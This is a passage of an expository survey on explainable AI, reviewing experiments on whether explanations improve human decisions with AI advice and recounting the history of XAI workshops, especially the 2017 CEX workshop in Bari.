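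Now the bank adds explanations, which lead her to accept 79 of the right recommendations and 17 of the wrong ones. Her score falls to 79 + 3 = 82, even though she follows good advice more often than before.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the common definition depends on luck. Two loan applicants with identical records may get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. Accepting the recommendation would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew. The over-reliance figures below follow the common definition because the experimenters used it.

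### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model leads to better decisions. They asked 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One group had no model. The rest had help from a linear model that used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some of them saw the weights in the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model's rounded predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

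For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best, but they followed it no more closely than other participants followed an eight-fact model whose weights were hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments, because there the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

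The last two apartments were odd, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its predictions were much too high. People who saw the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box, even though the formula showed the $350,000. They also made larger errors on the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real selling price to compare with. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, and got much the same results.

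They suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the layout was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear models almost disappeared. In another, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Those who then saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than people who saw a clear model in the first two experiments.

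The four experiments had about 3,800 participants, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the finding about mistakes is based on only two apartments, one of which the researchers invented, and on participants who don't price apartments for a living.

### Reasons that persuade

Many earlier studies found that explanations improve decisions, but in those studies the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI 74.6 per cent. With a gap that large, anything that makes people defer to the AI, even a bad explanation, will raise their accuracy.

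Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people, and screening left about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighted words chosen by LIME or a human expert, and for the LSAT, it was a short argument written by an expert.

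On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw its explanation. In all three tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their joint performance in any of them.

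The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on about 84% of beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other 16%. On book reviews, by contrast, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could spot those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

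### Mazes

Explanations did help in the experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the recommended exit. If the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

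In a study with 340 participants, highlighted paths made no measurable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), they reduced over-reliance, and participants were more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. A highlighted path saves little work in a small maze, which anyone can solve unaided. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but following a highlighted path through it is still fairly quick.

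They tested this idea by changing the effort and the reward. Some people got an explanation as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Their over-reliance was higher than with highlighted paths and no different from that with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In a test with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

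The results are strong evidence that people don't always ignore explanations. But the mazes were a favourable case, because the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. There is no such visible error when a loan model relies too heavily on postcodes.

### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld think this difference explains most of the conflicting results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this well, as does a highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review does not, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

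Fok and Weld listed 29 published comparisons to support their argument. In five, the explanations allowed people to verify answers, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24 they did not, and only three of those showed complementary performance, which people also achieved when shown only the AI's confidence. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable. They also count a quiz experiment among the five successes, although Bansal and colleagues, including both of them, had earlier listed what seems to be the same experiment among studies without complementary performance.

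If they are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than one might think. A path to the exit is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way. A list of the model's weights can be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer can't learn from it whether an applicant will repay. She can't learn that for certain from anything in the application. An explanation can still reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But models also make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. They sometimes reach the right answer for a bad reason too, so an officer who rejects the reason may also reject a correct answer.

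Explanations may also have weak effects because they contain nothing the person didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments from this point of view. In one, on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. In the other, on judging whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations added little to what people could work out by reading, so people had little to gain from them.

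### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help outperforms about 74 per cent of people without it. However, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

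Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone mattered far more. When the person was more accurate, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the AI's own score, so a bank in that position would do better to let the model decide. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

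The same three researchers have since automated the work with a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, reads them and updates the averages (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results included the AI's own score.

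Explanations look better in the new analysis, where they were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that they help people catch mistakes, because an explanation that merely persuades a person to follow the AI will produce the same gain when the AI is more accurate. The result also comes from comparing experiments that differ in other ways, and the researchers, who call it exploratory, tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

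### Explanations from language models

Individual experiments with language models still give mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. They scored 48.5 per cent when they saw only its answers, 55.5 per cent with explanations by experts, and 72.5 per cent with explanations by a language model. The last group did clearly better than the AI alone and recovered best from the AI's errors.

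These questions suit explanation because a reader can check a written argument against the text of the question. But Bansal and colleagues had also tested written arguments on LSAT questions and found no benefit, so the quality or style of the arguments may matter a great deal. The new result probably comes from a small sample, since its published statistics imply about 80 to 90 people across four conditions.

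Other results resemble the older ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations a language model wrote to be persuasive did not improve decisions. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. That share was about the same among people given neutral explanations, and lower among those given explanations that varied in persuasiveness from the neutral version. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check reduced over-reliance.

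But sources don't help people who never look at them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. A busy loan officer could likewise ignore the credit report that a bank attaches to every recommendation.

The form of the explanation may also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and others in which people classified cases with a model's help, using tables of facts in one experiment and texts in the other. Showing people similar past cases improved their overall performance in at least one experiment, but highlighting the important inputs did not improve it in either.

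### Making people think first

Designers can delay an AI's advice to discourage people from accepting it without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

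When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent of the time if there was a delay or an extra step. The first group found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these cases and the second in 27 per cent. People without any AI found it in 49 per cent, so the wrong advice made both groups less accurate.

Over all the meals, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56 and 57 per cent). Since the delays helped when the AI was wrong, they must have made people do worse when it was right. Judging by the published averages, scores in those cases fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. People who said they trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to judge such a system by how much its users like it.

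A more radical proposal is to stop recommending answers. The system would present evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person, so the loan officer would see reasons to approve Anna as well as reasons to refuse her. Fok and Weld discuss the idea without testing it. Bansal and colleagues tested something close, a system that highlighted words supporting each verdict on a review but still recommended one. In their pilot study, people followed the AI's mistakes less often with this version, but in the main study they were no more accurate overall than when only one side was highlighted. They also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but doubting it helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their scores didn't improve significantly.

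Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, want people and machines to exchange explanations over several rounds. A specialist can reject the machine's explanation and supply their own knowledge. In drug design experiments they cite, definitions of chemical structures improved one type of neural network on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63. These experiments are good evidence that machines can use what chemists know, but they didn't test whether the chemists then made better decisions.

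People might also get better at using explanations if they found out afterwards whether the advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the effect could be zero.

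No study in the collection varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the contrast. Bansal's participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help them. For loans, such feedback would be slow and incomplete anyway.

### Who uses explanations at work

Most of these experiments are designed around a user like the loan officer. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations, and about thirty of those people discussed how their organisations already used explanations. The most common users, however, were engineers looking for faults in models they had built, followed by experts in the subject, such as loan officers and content moderators. The organisations seldom showed explanations to the people affected by a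 decision.

Most of them scored the importance of each input, usually with Shapley values. None of the people interviewed reported deploying global explanations. One researcher recalled that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a formality.

Organisations kept explanations internal for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, and some organisations had a person check them before anyone else saw them. Some methods were too slow to answer a customer immediately, and an explanation could leak private information about the training data. Data scientists who didn't yet use explanations mentioned other needs, including internal audits and the duty to give customers reasons.

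We can't tell from the interviews how common any of this was, since most of the organisations using explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. The interviews also took place before chatbots, which give anyone an explanation on request. But it makes sense that engineers were the main users, because they have time to test what an explanation suggests, whereas a loan officer has to decide about Anna today.

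## How does a workshop work, and what happened at the one in Bari?

Finding out whether explanations help people takes both psychologists and programmers, who mostly publish in different places. A workshop is a cheap way to bring them together for a day or two, because a larger conference supplies the rooms and many of the participants.

### From proposal to proceedings

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) published rules for the workshops at its 2026 meeting, held in Bremen, Germany, together with the European conference ECAI. Anyone in the field could propose one. A proposal had to contain a call for papers, a schedule, an estimate of the audience and a tentative programme committee, the researchers who review the papers. It also had to name two to four organisers, preferably from more than one institution, and list any similar workshops of recent years.

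A conference committee chose among the proposals based on their topic and quality, the organisers' experience and any past attendance figures. It could also ask people with overlapping ideas to merge them. Proposals were due on 6 February, decisions followed on 6 March, and the workshops ran from 15 to 17 August, just before the main conference.

In that time they issue the call, and researchers send in short papers. Committee members review these, usually more lightly than they would for a conference, and the organisers decide which to accept. The organisers also invite a speaker or two and plan the talks and discussion. IJCAI required them to set up a website, advertise the workshop, publish a preliminary programme before registration opened, and moderate the sessions. The conference provided a meeting place, logistical support and publicity for the workshops as a group. Participants paid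 a separate workshop fee, and IJCAI could cancel a workshop if attendance didn't cover its running costs.

IJCAI's rules don't cover proceedings. Some organisers publish formal proceedings, while others only post the papers on a website so that the authors can still submit the same work to a conference.

The rules encourage several kinds of workshop, including ones for "groups that are unaware of each other's research". The 2017 workshop in Bari was an attempt at this kind.

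### Compared with a conference or a seminar

The main track of a large AI conference is more selective. Several reviewers read each paper, the authors can often reply to them, and the conference rejects most submissions. An accepted paper counts as a finished publication, so a half-formed idea is unlikely to get in. If it does, there is little time to discuss it, because the authors may get only a few minutes to present or a spot in a crowded poster session.

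The seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in south-western Germany, are at the other extreme. The centre invites a few dozen researchers to spend most of a week there. Nobody has to submit a paper, and people can present unfinished work. At a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Speith presented preliminary results from a literature review in a talk titled *A Review of Taxonomies of XAI Evaluation Methods*. In 160 publications, he had found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable systems. The seminar's published report contains a short abstract of the talk.

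A seminar gives people more time to develop an idea than a workshop does, but attending one requires an invitation. An unknown doctoral student can take part in a workshop if the committee accepts her paper.

One of the Bari papers began at a May 2017 Dagstuhl seminar on human-like neural-symbolic computing, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. Doran and colleagues credit the seminar with providing the environment in which they developed their ideas. By November they had a short paper on the difference between interpretable and comprehensible systems. Its only data was a small word count. A main conference track would probably have asked for more evidence, but the paper was suitable for discussion among thirty people.

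### What the organisers wanted

The workshop was called Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML (CEX). Tarek Besold, then at the University of Bremen, and Oliver Kutz, of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in northern Italy, organised it (*Organisers*, 2017). They held it alongside the annual conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence.

According to the statement of goals on the CEX 2017 website, the field had few if any generally accepted definitions of what makes a system "comprehensible" or "explainable", and research on interpretability, with few exceptions, stopped long before it reached complex situations with actual users. The home page, *Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML* (2017), turned these criticisms into questions about what an explanation of an intelligent system is, what it means to comprehend one, and how the design of human-machine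 interaction can take this into account.

The first complaint was fair, and Lipton had made much the same one the year before. Researchers had not agreed on a definition, though candidates existed, including the one that Besold, Muggleton and their colleagues had already tried out on students.

The organisers invited AI researchers, cognitive scientists, psychologists, specialists in human-computer interaction, people from industry, and ontologists, who write formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject and how they are related. They mainly wanted these groups to exchange ideas and approaches, as the start of a longer discussion.

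### From the call to the printed papers

Besold sent the *1st Call for Papers* (2017) to a mailing list for description logic, a family of formal languages that ontologists use. A later call on the Logic List (2017) gave authors five more days to submit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2017 | First call for papers |
| 27 July, extended to 1 August | Deadline for papers |
| 10 September | Decisions due |
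| 30 September | Final versions due |
| 16 and 17 November | Workshop |
| 11 March 2018 | Proceedings published |

According to its final call for papers, CEX 2017 accepted original work in two formats. Full papers, on research or practical experience, could have up to 10 pages, and short papers, for position statements and technical notes, up to 6, not counting references. The committee, which had grown from 15 members in the first call to 17, was to judge submissions on relevance, originality, significance, technical quality and organisation.

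It had 40 days for this. Authors then had 20 days to revise, enough to correct a paper but hardly enough to run a new experiment a reviewer had asked for.

The workshop interpreted "original" loosely. The paper by Confalonieri and colleagues extends definitions from two of their other 2017 papers, and half of it closely follows one of them. Alonso and Mencar mostly summarise a framework they had already published. Both papers would have been hard to get into a main conference track, but a summary can be useful at a workshop where most of the audience comes from another field.

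### Five hours in Bari

The published programme for CEX 2017 totals five hours over two days. It gave five papers 25 minutes each, two keynote talks 45 minutes each, and general discussion 20 minutes on the first day and 40 on the second. The welcome and goodbye took the remaining 25 minutes.

The first morning began with Doran and colleagues' typology, followed by Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree. After a break of four and a half hours, the workshop resumed at 16:30 with a keynote by Alexandra Kirsch and then Alonso and Mencar's paper. The second day began with a keynote by Luc Steels and continued with Galliani's paper and the one by Confalonieri and colleagues.

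The final call had announced four invited speakers: Kirsch, Steels, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Barbara Hammer. Hammer had been announced first, in May. She and Garcez were also on the programme committee, but neither is listed in the programme, which gives no reason for the omission.

General discussion took up one hour in five, a high share, and each paper's slot probably also included some questions. Since the workshop's main aim was exchange between fields, those discussions may have been the most valuable part. The proceedings don't record them, so people who weren't there can't tell whether the ontologists and the neural-network researchers learned anything from one another.

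The content of Steels's keynote is also lost. The programme gives no title for it, and the table of contents in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only Kirsch's keynote. Steels is known for experiments in which robots develop a shared vocabulary by playing language games, which would have suited the theme well.

### Explain to whom?

Kirsch, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, took up the organisers' second complaint. In *Explain to whom?* (Kirsch, 2017), she argued that researchers who propose ways of making AI understandable usually don't involve users and often don't even mention them. Yet the purpose of an explanation is to make people willing to accept a machine's decision or better able to interact with it. She concluded that researchers must evaluate explanations with some form of user testing.

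Her criticism applied to the five papers alongside hers. Four reported no test with readers, and the fifth, Galliani's, presented a theoretical framework.

The conclusion has held up well. For example, nobody could have learned just by reading the apartment-price formula that showing it to people would make them worse at correcting its mistakes. But the field has been slow to follow Kirsch's advice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and still found such evaluations sparse.

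However, the two purposes she named can conflict. An explanation that makes Anna more willing to accept a refusal may also make her less likely to notice that it was a mistake. Explanations had this effect in Bansal's experiment with beer reviews, and it would have counted as a success in a user test that measures acceptance. User testing alone also can't establish that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's system with the highlighted punctuation shows. Researchers need both Kirsch's tests and checks against the model.

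### Words with the right meaning

The paper closest to an everyday application was Alonso and Mencar's *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*. A "cognitive city" is one where residents and machines exchange information and solve problems together. Alonso and Mencar argued that black boxes are unsuitable for this and proposed fuzzy systems instead.

In fuzzy logic, a household's electricity use can be high to a degree between 0 and 1, rather than just high or not high. Suppose a household's use is high to degree 0.7, and the average for comparable households is high to degree 0.9. Under one of the paper's rules, if the household's use is high and the average is high, then the household's use is similar to that of others in its group. The "and" is commonly computed by taking the smaller of the two degrees, so the conclusion holds to degree 0.7.

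Their framework has three stages. The first collects data from people and machines. In the second, the program interprets the data with fuzzy rules like this one and calculates which findings are relevant to the reader. The third turns those findings into sentences. In a European project on saving energy at home, the program also took into account the household's consumer type and the messages it had already received. It then produced a report of text and graphs with advice for that household. Alonso and Mencar had used the same framework to inform people in Gijón, Spain, about their buses.

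The paper's most useful idea is to define a system as interpretable if the meaning a word has in the system closely matches the meaning the user infers from it. If the program labels a household's consumption "high" at 10 units a day or more, but the residents would use that word only from 20, they can read every rule and still misunderstand the report. Fuzzy logic doesn't prevent this, as Alonso and Mencar pointed out, so designers have to choose the words and their boundaries carefully.

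One could test this by asking residents where "high" begins, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. Alonso and Mencar conceded that research on the interpretability of fuzzy systems relied mostly on common-sense arguments and rules of thumb. They called their own system a first step and said they still had to deal with cost and scale.

They also used "comprehensibility" and "interpretability" as synonyms. A few hours earlier at the same workshop, Doran and colleagues had presented a paper whose main point was that the two are different. Later writers cite Kirsch for another term, "legibility".

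### Two papers on concepts

The remaining papers came from Kutz's university in Bozen-Bolzano and had less to do with explaining anything to people.

In *Towards an algebraic approach to theory and concept evaluation*, Galliani set out a mathematical framework for assigning values to theories and the concepts within them. He used it to define "theory formation games", which he proposed as a way to evaluate programs for computational creativity. The two possible applications were a search for systems of logical rules and a type of readable model, the falling rule list with added definitions.

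In a falling rule list, the first rule picks out the cases with the highest estimated risk, and the risk falls with each rule after it. A bank could define "overstretched" as having debts above 40 per cent of income and two late payments, then use the word in several rules. Whether such a definition is worth adding is a sensible question, but a definition that shortens the model may not help its readers. Named combinations of conditions slowed people down in Narayanan's experiment, and helper rules generally did not help people in Muggleton's.

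Confalonieri, Troquard and colleagues (2017), in *Two Applications of Concept Refinement*, worked with operations that make a concept more general or more specific, one step at a time. An ontology of loans might lead from "mortgage" to "secured loan", "loan", "contract" and finally "thing", the most general concept. Counting such steps gives a measure of how similar two concepts are:

S = c / (c + a + b)

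Here a and b are the numbers of steps from each concept to their nearest common generalisation, and c is the number of steps from there to "thing". If "mortgage" and "car loan" are each one step below "secured loan", which is three steps below "thing", their similarity is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. If two concepts have only "thing" in common, c is 0, so their similarity is also 0.

A program can use these figures to sort concepts into groups. It then reports the common generalisation of each group to justify the grouping, for example that mortgages and car loans are both secured loans. The paper touches on explanation only here.

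The second application is about experts who vote on what an ontology should contain. Three experts whose views are each consistent can produce an inconsistent majority. Suppose all three agree that student loans exist. The first also believes that student loans are consumer loans and that consumer loans are risky. The second believes that student loans are consumer loans but aren't risky. The third believes that consumer loans are risky but student loans aren't. Two of the three votes then go to each of the statements that student loans are consumer loans, that consumer loans are risky, and that student loans aren't risky, which can't all be true if student loans exist.

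Confalonieri and colleagues restore consistency by weakening one of the statements rather than deleting it, which would lose information. "Consumer loans are risky" could become "car loans are risky", which is compatible with the other two. Their algorithm finds every smallest set of conflicting statements, weakens one statement in each by as few steps as possible, and repeats this until no conflict remains. In the worst case, the algorithm weakens a statement until it carries no information.

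The paper gives no experimental results, since the full implementation was still in progress, and doesn't discuss who would read the repaired ontology. The work may be relevant to Doran and colleagues' "truly explainable" system, which derives its explanations from a store of knowledge. If that store contains a contradiction, the system can derive almost any explanation from it, so someone has to repair it first. Neither paper mentions this connection, although their authors were at the same small meeting.

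### Organisers among the authors

The organisers co-wrote two of the five contributed papers, Besold the typology paper and Kutz the one on concept refinement. Three members of the programme committee, Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Rafael Peñaloza, were also co-authors on these two papers. Galliani wrote a third paper alone and co-wrote the one on concept refinement. Only Frosst and Hinton's paper and Alonso and Mencar's came from outside this group, and Mencar worked at the University of Bari.

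Organisers often submit papers to a first workshop because they care about the subject and need a programme, so this isn't evidence of anything improper. But it means that the five papers at CEX came from fewer independent groups than their number suggests. None came from a psychology department, despite the invitation, and Frosst and Hinton, who worked at Google, were the only contributors from industry.

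It also limits what a reader can infer about a paper's quality from its acceptance. Committee members may have had to judge papers by the organisers who appointed them, and nothing in the calls shows how the organisers dealt with that. The number of submissions isn't on the workshop's website or the proceedings page either, so a reader can't tell whether the committee selected from 30 papers or accepted nearly all of 6.

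### What came afterwards

Nearly four months after the meeting, Besold and Kutz (2018) published the proceedings, *Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and ML 2017*, in CEUR-WS, a free online series that many computer science workshops use. The call had mentioned a possible journal special issue, depending on the number and quality of the papers, but neither the workshop's website nor the proceedings page announces one.

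Of the five papers, the ones on the soft decision tree and the typology have had the most visible influence since. Researchers who turn networks into trees compare their methods with Frosst and Hinton's, and Doran and colleagues are still cited in efforts to sort out the field's vocabulary. The group in Bozen-Bolzano published experiments comparing weakening statements with deleting them at AAAI 2018, a major AI conference. That was too soon after Bari for the workshop to have prompted the research.

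CEX appears on the title page of its proceedings as the "First International Workshop" on its subject. There seems to have been no second, since the website covers only 2017 and no later proceedings are on record. Besold edited the *Pre-Proceedings of the Cognitive Computation Symposium* (2018) for a one-day meeting in London the following February, where Hammer was among the invited speakers, but its theme was alternatives to deep learning.

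The subject continued in Italy under the name "explainable AI". APICe's *2nd Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced a two-day meeting in Milan. Its organisers complained that most researchers were still trying to make their models more effective at the expense of explainability.

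## What have workshops contributed, and where do they fall short?

Besold and Kutz published the Bari papers as the proceedings of a "First International Workshop", but researchers had already been holding meetings on explanation for twelve years.

### From ExaCt to Bremen

Roth-Berghofer, Schulz and colleagues (2008), in *Proceedings of the ECAI-08 Workshop on Explanation-aware Computing ExaCt2008*, trace their ExaCt series back to a 2005 symposium of AAAI, the main American AI society, and a workshop at its 2007 conference. The 2008 meeting was in Patras, Greece, and the fifth was in Lisbon in August 2010. The fifth workshop's stated main goal was to bring together people from industry and universities, and from fields as different as informatics, philosophy and sociology (Roth-Berghofer, Tintarev and colleagues, 2010, *Explanation-aware Computing ExaCt 2010, Proceedings of the 5th International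 ExaCt Workshop*). Besold and Kutz had much the same goal seven years later. For 2012, the ExaCt organisers also planned demonstrations of working systems and open discussion sessions, according to PhilEvents' *Explanation-aware computing (ExaCt 2012)*.

A second series began in New York on 23 June 2016 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list 24 papers, and the invited speakers included the economist Susan Athey and the psychologist Jacob Feldman. The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) list nine papers from the next, smaller meeting in Sydney. The series reached its fifth edition at ICML in July 2020.

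At least four workshops on explanation took place between August and November 2017: the one in Sydney, one at IJCAI in Melbourne, CEX in Bari, and Explainable Computational Intelligence (XCI) in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. XCI was a very small workshop held at a conference on software that writes text. *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence* (Pereira-Fariña and Reed, 2017) reports that it accepted four of the seven short papers submitted and lasted four and a half hours, including an hour of open discussion. The organisers had noticed that most of the recent workshops concentrated on machine learning, so they focused on how to present explanations and on the psychology behind them.

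The IJCAI Workshop on XAI is still running. Because of the pandemic, its organisers held the 2020 meeting online in January 2021, with one programme for the Americas and another for Europe. That meeting had 18 papers. In 2026 the workshop met in Bremen on 15 and 16 August. IJCAI listed 40 workshops for Bremen, one of which it cancelled, and this was one of only four planned for two days.

### One subject, many rooms

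As the subject grew, organisers took it to professional communities that already held their own meetings. The XAILA workshop, held in December 2018 at a conference on legal information systems in Groningen, in the Netherlands, included eight papers. Its organisers wanted AI researchers to discuss with legal scholars and practitioners what the law requires of an explanation. *2026 Third Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the medical domain* (Casalino, 2026) announced the third edition of EXPLIMED, a workshop for doctors and medical researchers. That edition, in Bremen, shared a day with a workshop on explainable AI in space.

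Other series formed around a technique. The fifth edition of XAI4CV, for computer vision, was planned for Denver in June 2026. ECXAI's *Workshop on Evolutionary Computing and Explainable AI @GECCO 2026* announced the fifth in a series for researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by varying and selecting them. Some use these algorithms to produce explanations, and others try to explain the algorithms. A list kept by Imperial College London also includes series on argumentation, logic and finance.

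Some workshops also changed their format. XAIxArts, a workshop on explainable AI for the arts held in London in July 2026, accepted pictorials and videos as well as papers. HCI International's *On the importance of explanation content for explainable AI* announced a four-hour meeting in July 2026 with no talks on the schedule. Each of the 8 to 25 participants needed an accepted position paper, and the group was to agree on research questions and rank them. The organisers thought researchers had compared types of explanation thoroughly but had neglected what an explanation should contain.

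Researchers who study the internals of language models mostly use the word "interpretability". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited papers for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NeurIPS, formerly called NIPS, has accepted 102 workshops for 11 to 13 December 2026. Four have some form of "interpret" in their titles, and only one of these also uses the abbreviation XAI.

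A radiologist is more likely to attend a workshop on medical explanations than one on explanations in general, and can better judge the examples there. But when workshops specialize, people working on the same problem may not meet. In Bremen, for example, the CLEAR-AI Workshop covered how to make transparency useful to the people who depend on a system. It ran on 16 August, at the same time as the second day of the XAI workshop, so nobody could attend both in full.

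### What became of the early ideas?

Workshops are supposed to let people present unfinished ideas, and there are good examples of this. At the New York workshop in 2016, Lipton complained that the word "interpretability" was undefined, without presenting an experiment. Doran and colleagues built their Bari paper on his argument the next year, and two magazines of the Association for Computing Machinery published Lipton's paper in 2018.

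At the same workshop, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's new data protection regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. *AI Magazine* published their paper in 2017, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed this claim, among others, that year. The CJEU recognised such a right nearly nine years after the workshop. In Sydney, some months before their main paper on SHAP appeared at NIPS, Lundberg and Lee presented a fast way to calculate exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees. This was one of the shortcuts that made SHAP practical.

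Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, from the philosophy department at Saarland University, also presented an idea at XCI that others later made prominent. They asked what would entitle a rejected job applicant to trust an automated hiring system. They wanted its explanation to be accurate, meaning that it gives the system's actual reasons, and graspable, meaning that it uses only concepts the applicant has. A made-up reason may be graspable without being accurate, while a record of every step inside a neural network is accurate but relies on concepts the applicant lacks.

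One proposal divides the work of explanation among three components. A "Confabulator" uses only the system's inputs and outputs to generate readable explanations that would fit them. An "Extractor" records what happened inside the system, in a form nobody can read. A "Matchmaker" then searches for the generated explanation that fits the record. The proposal came without an implementation, and the matching is the hard part. But its distinction between explanations that fit the outputs and those that also fit the internal record is close to the one Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020 between plausible and faithful explanations. The similarity doesn't prove influence, since two groups could easily arrive at the distinction separately.

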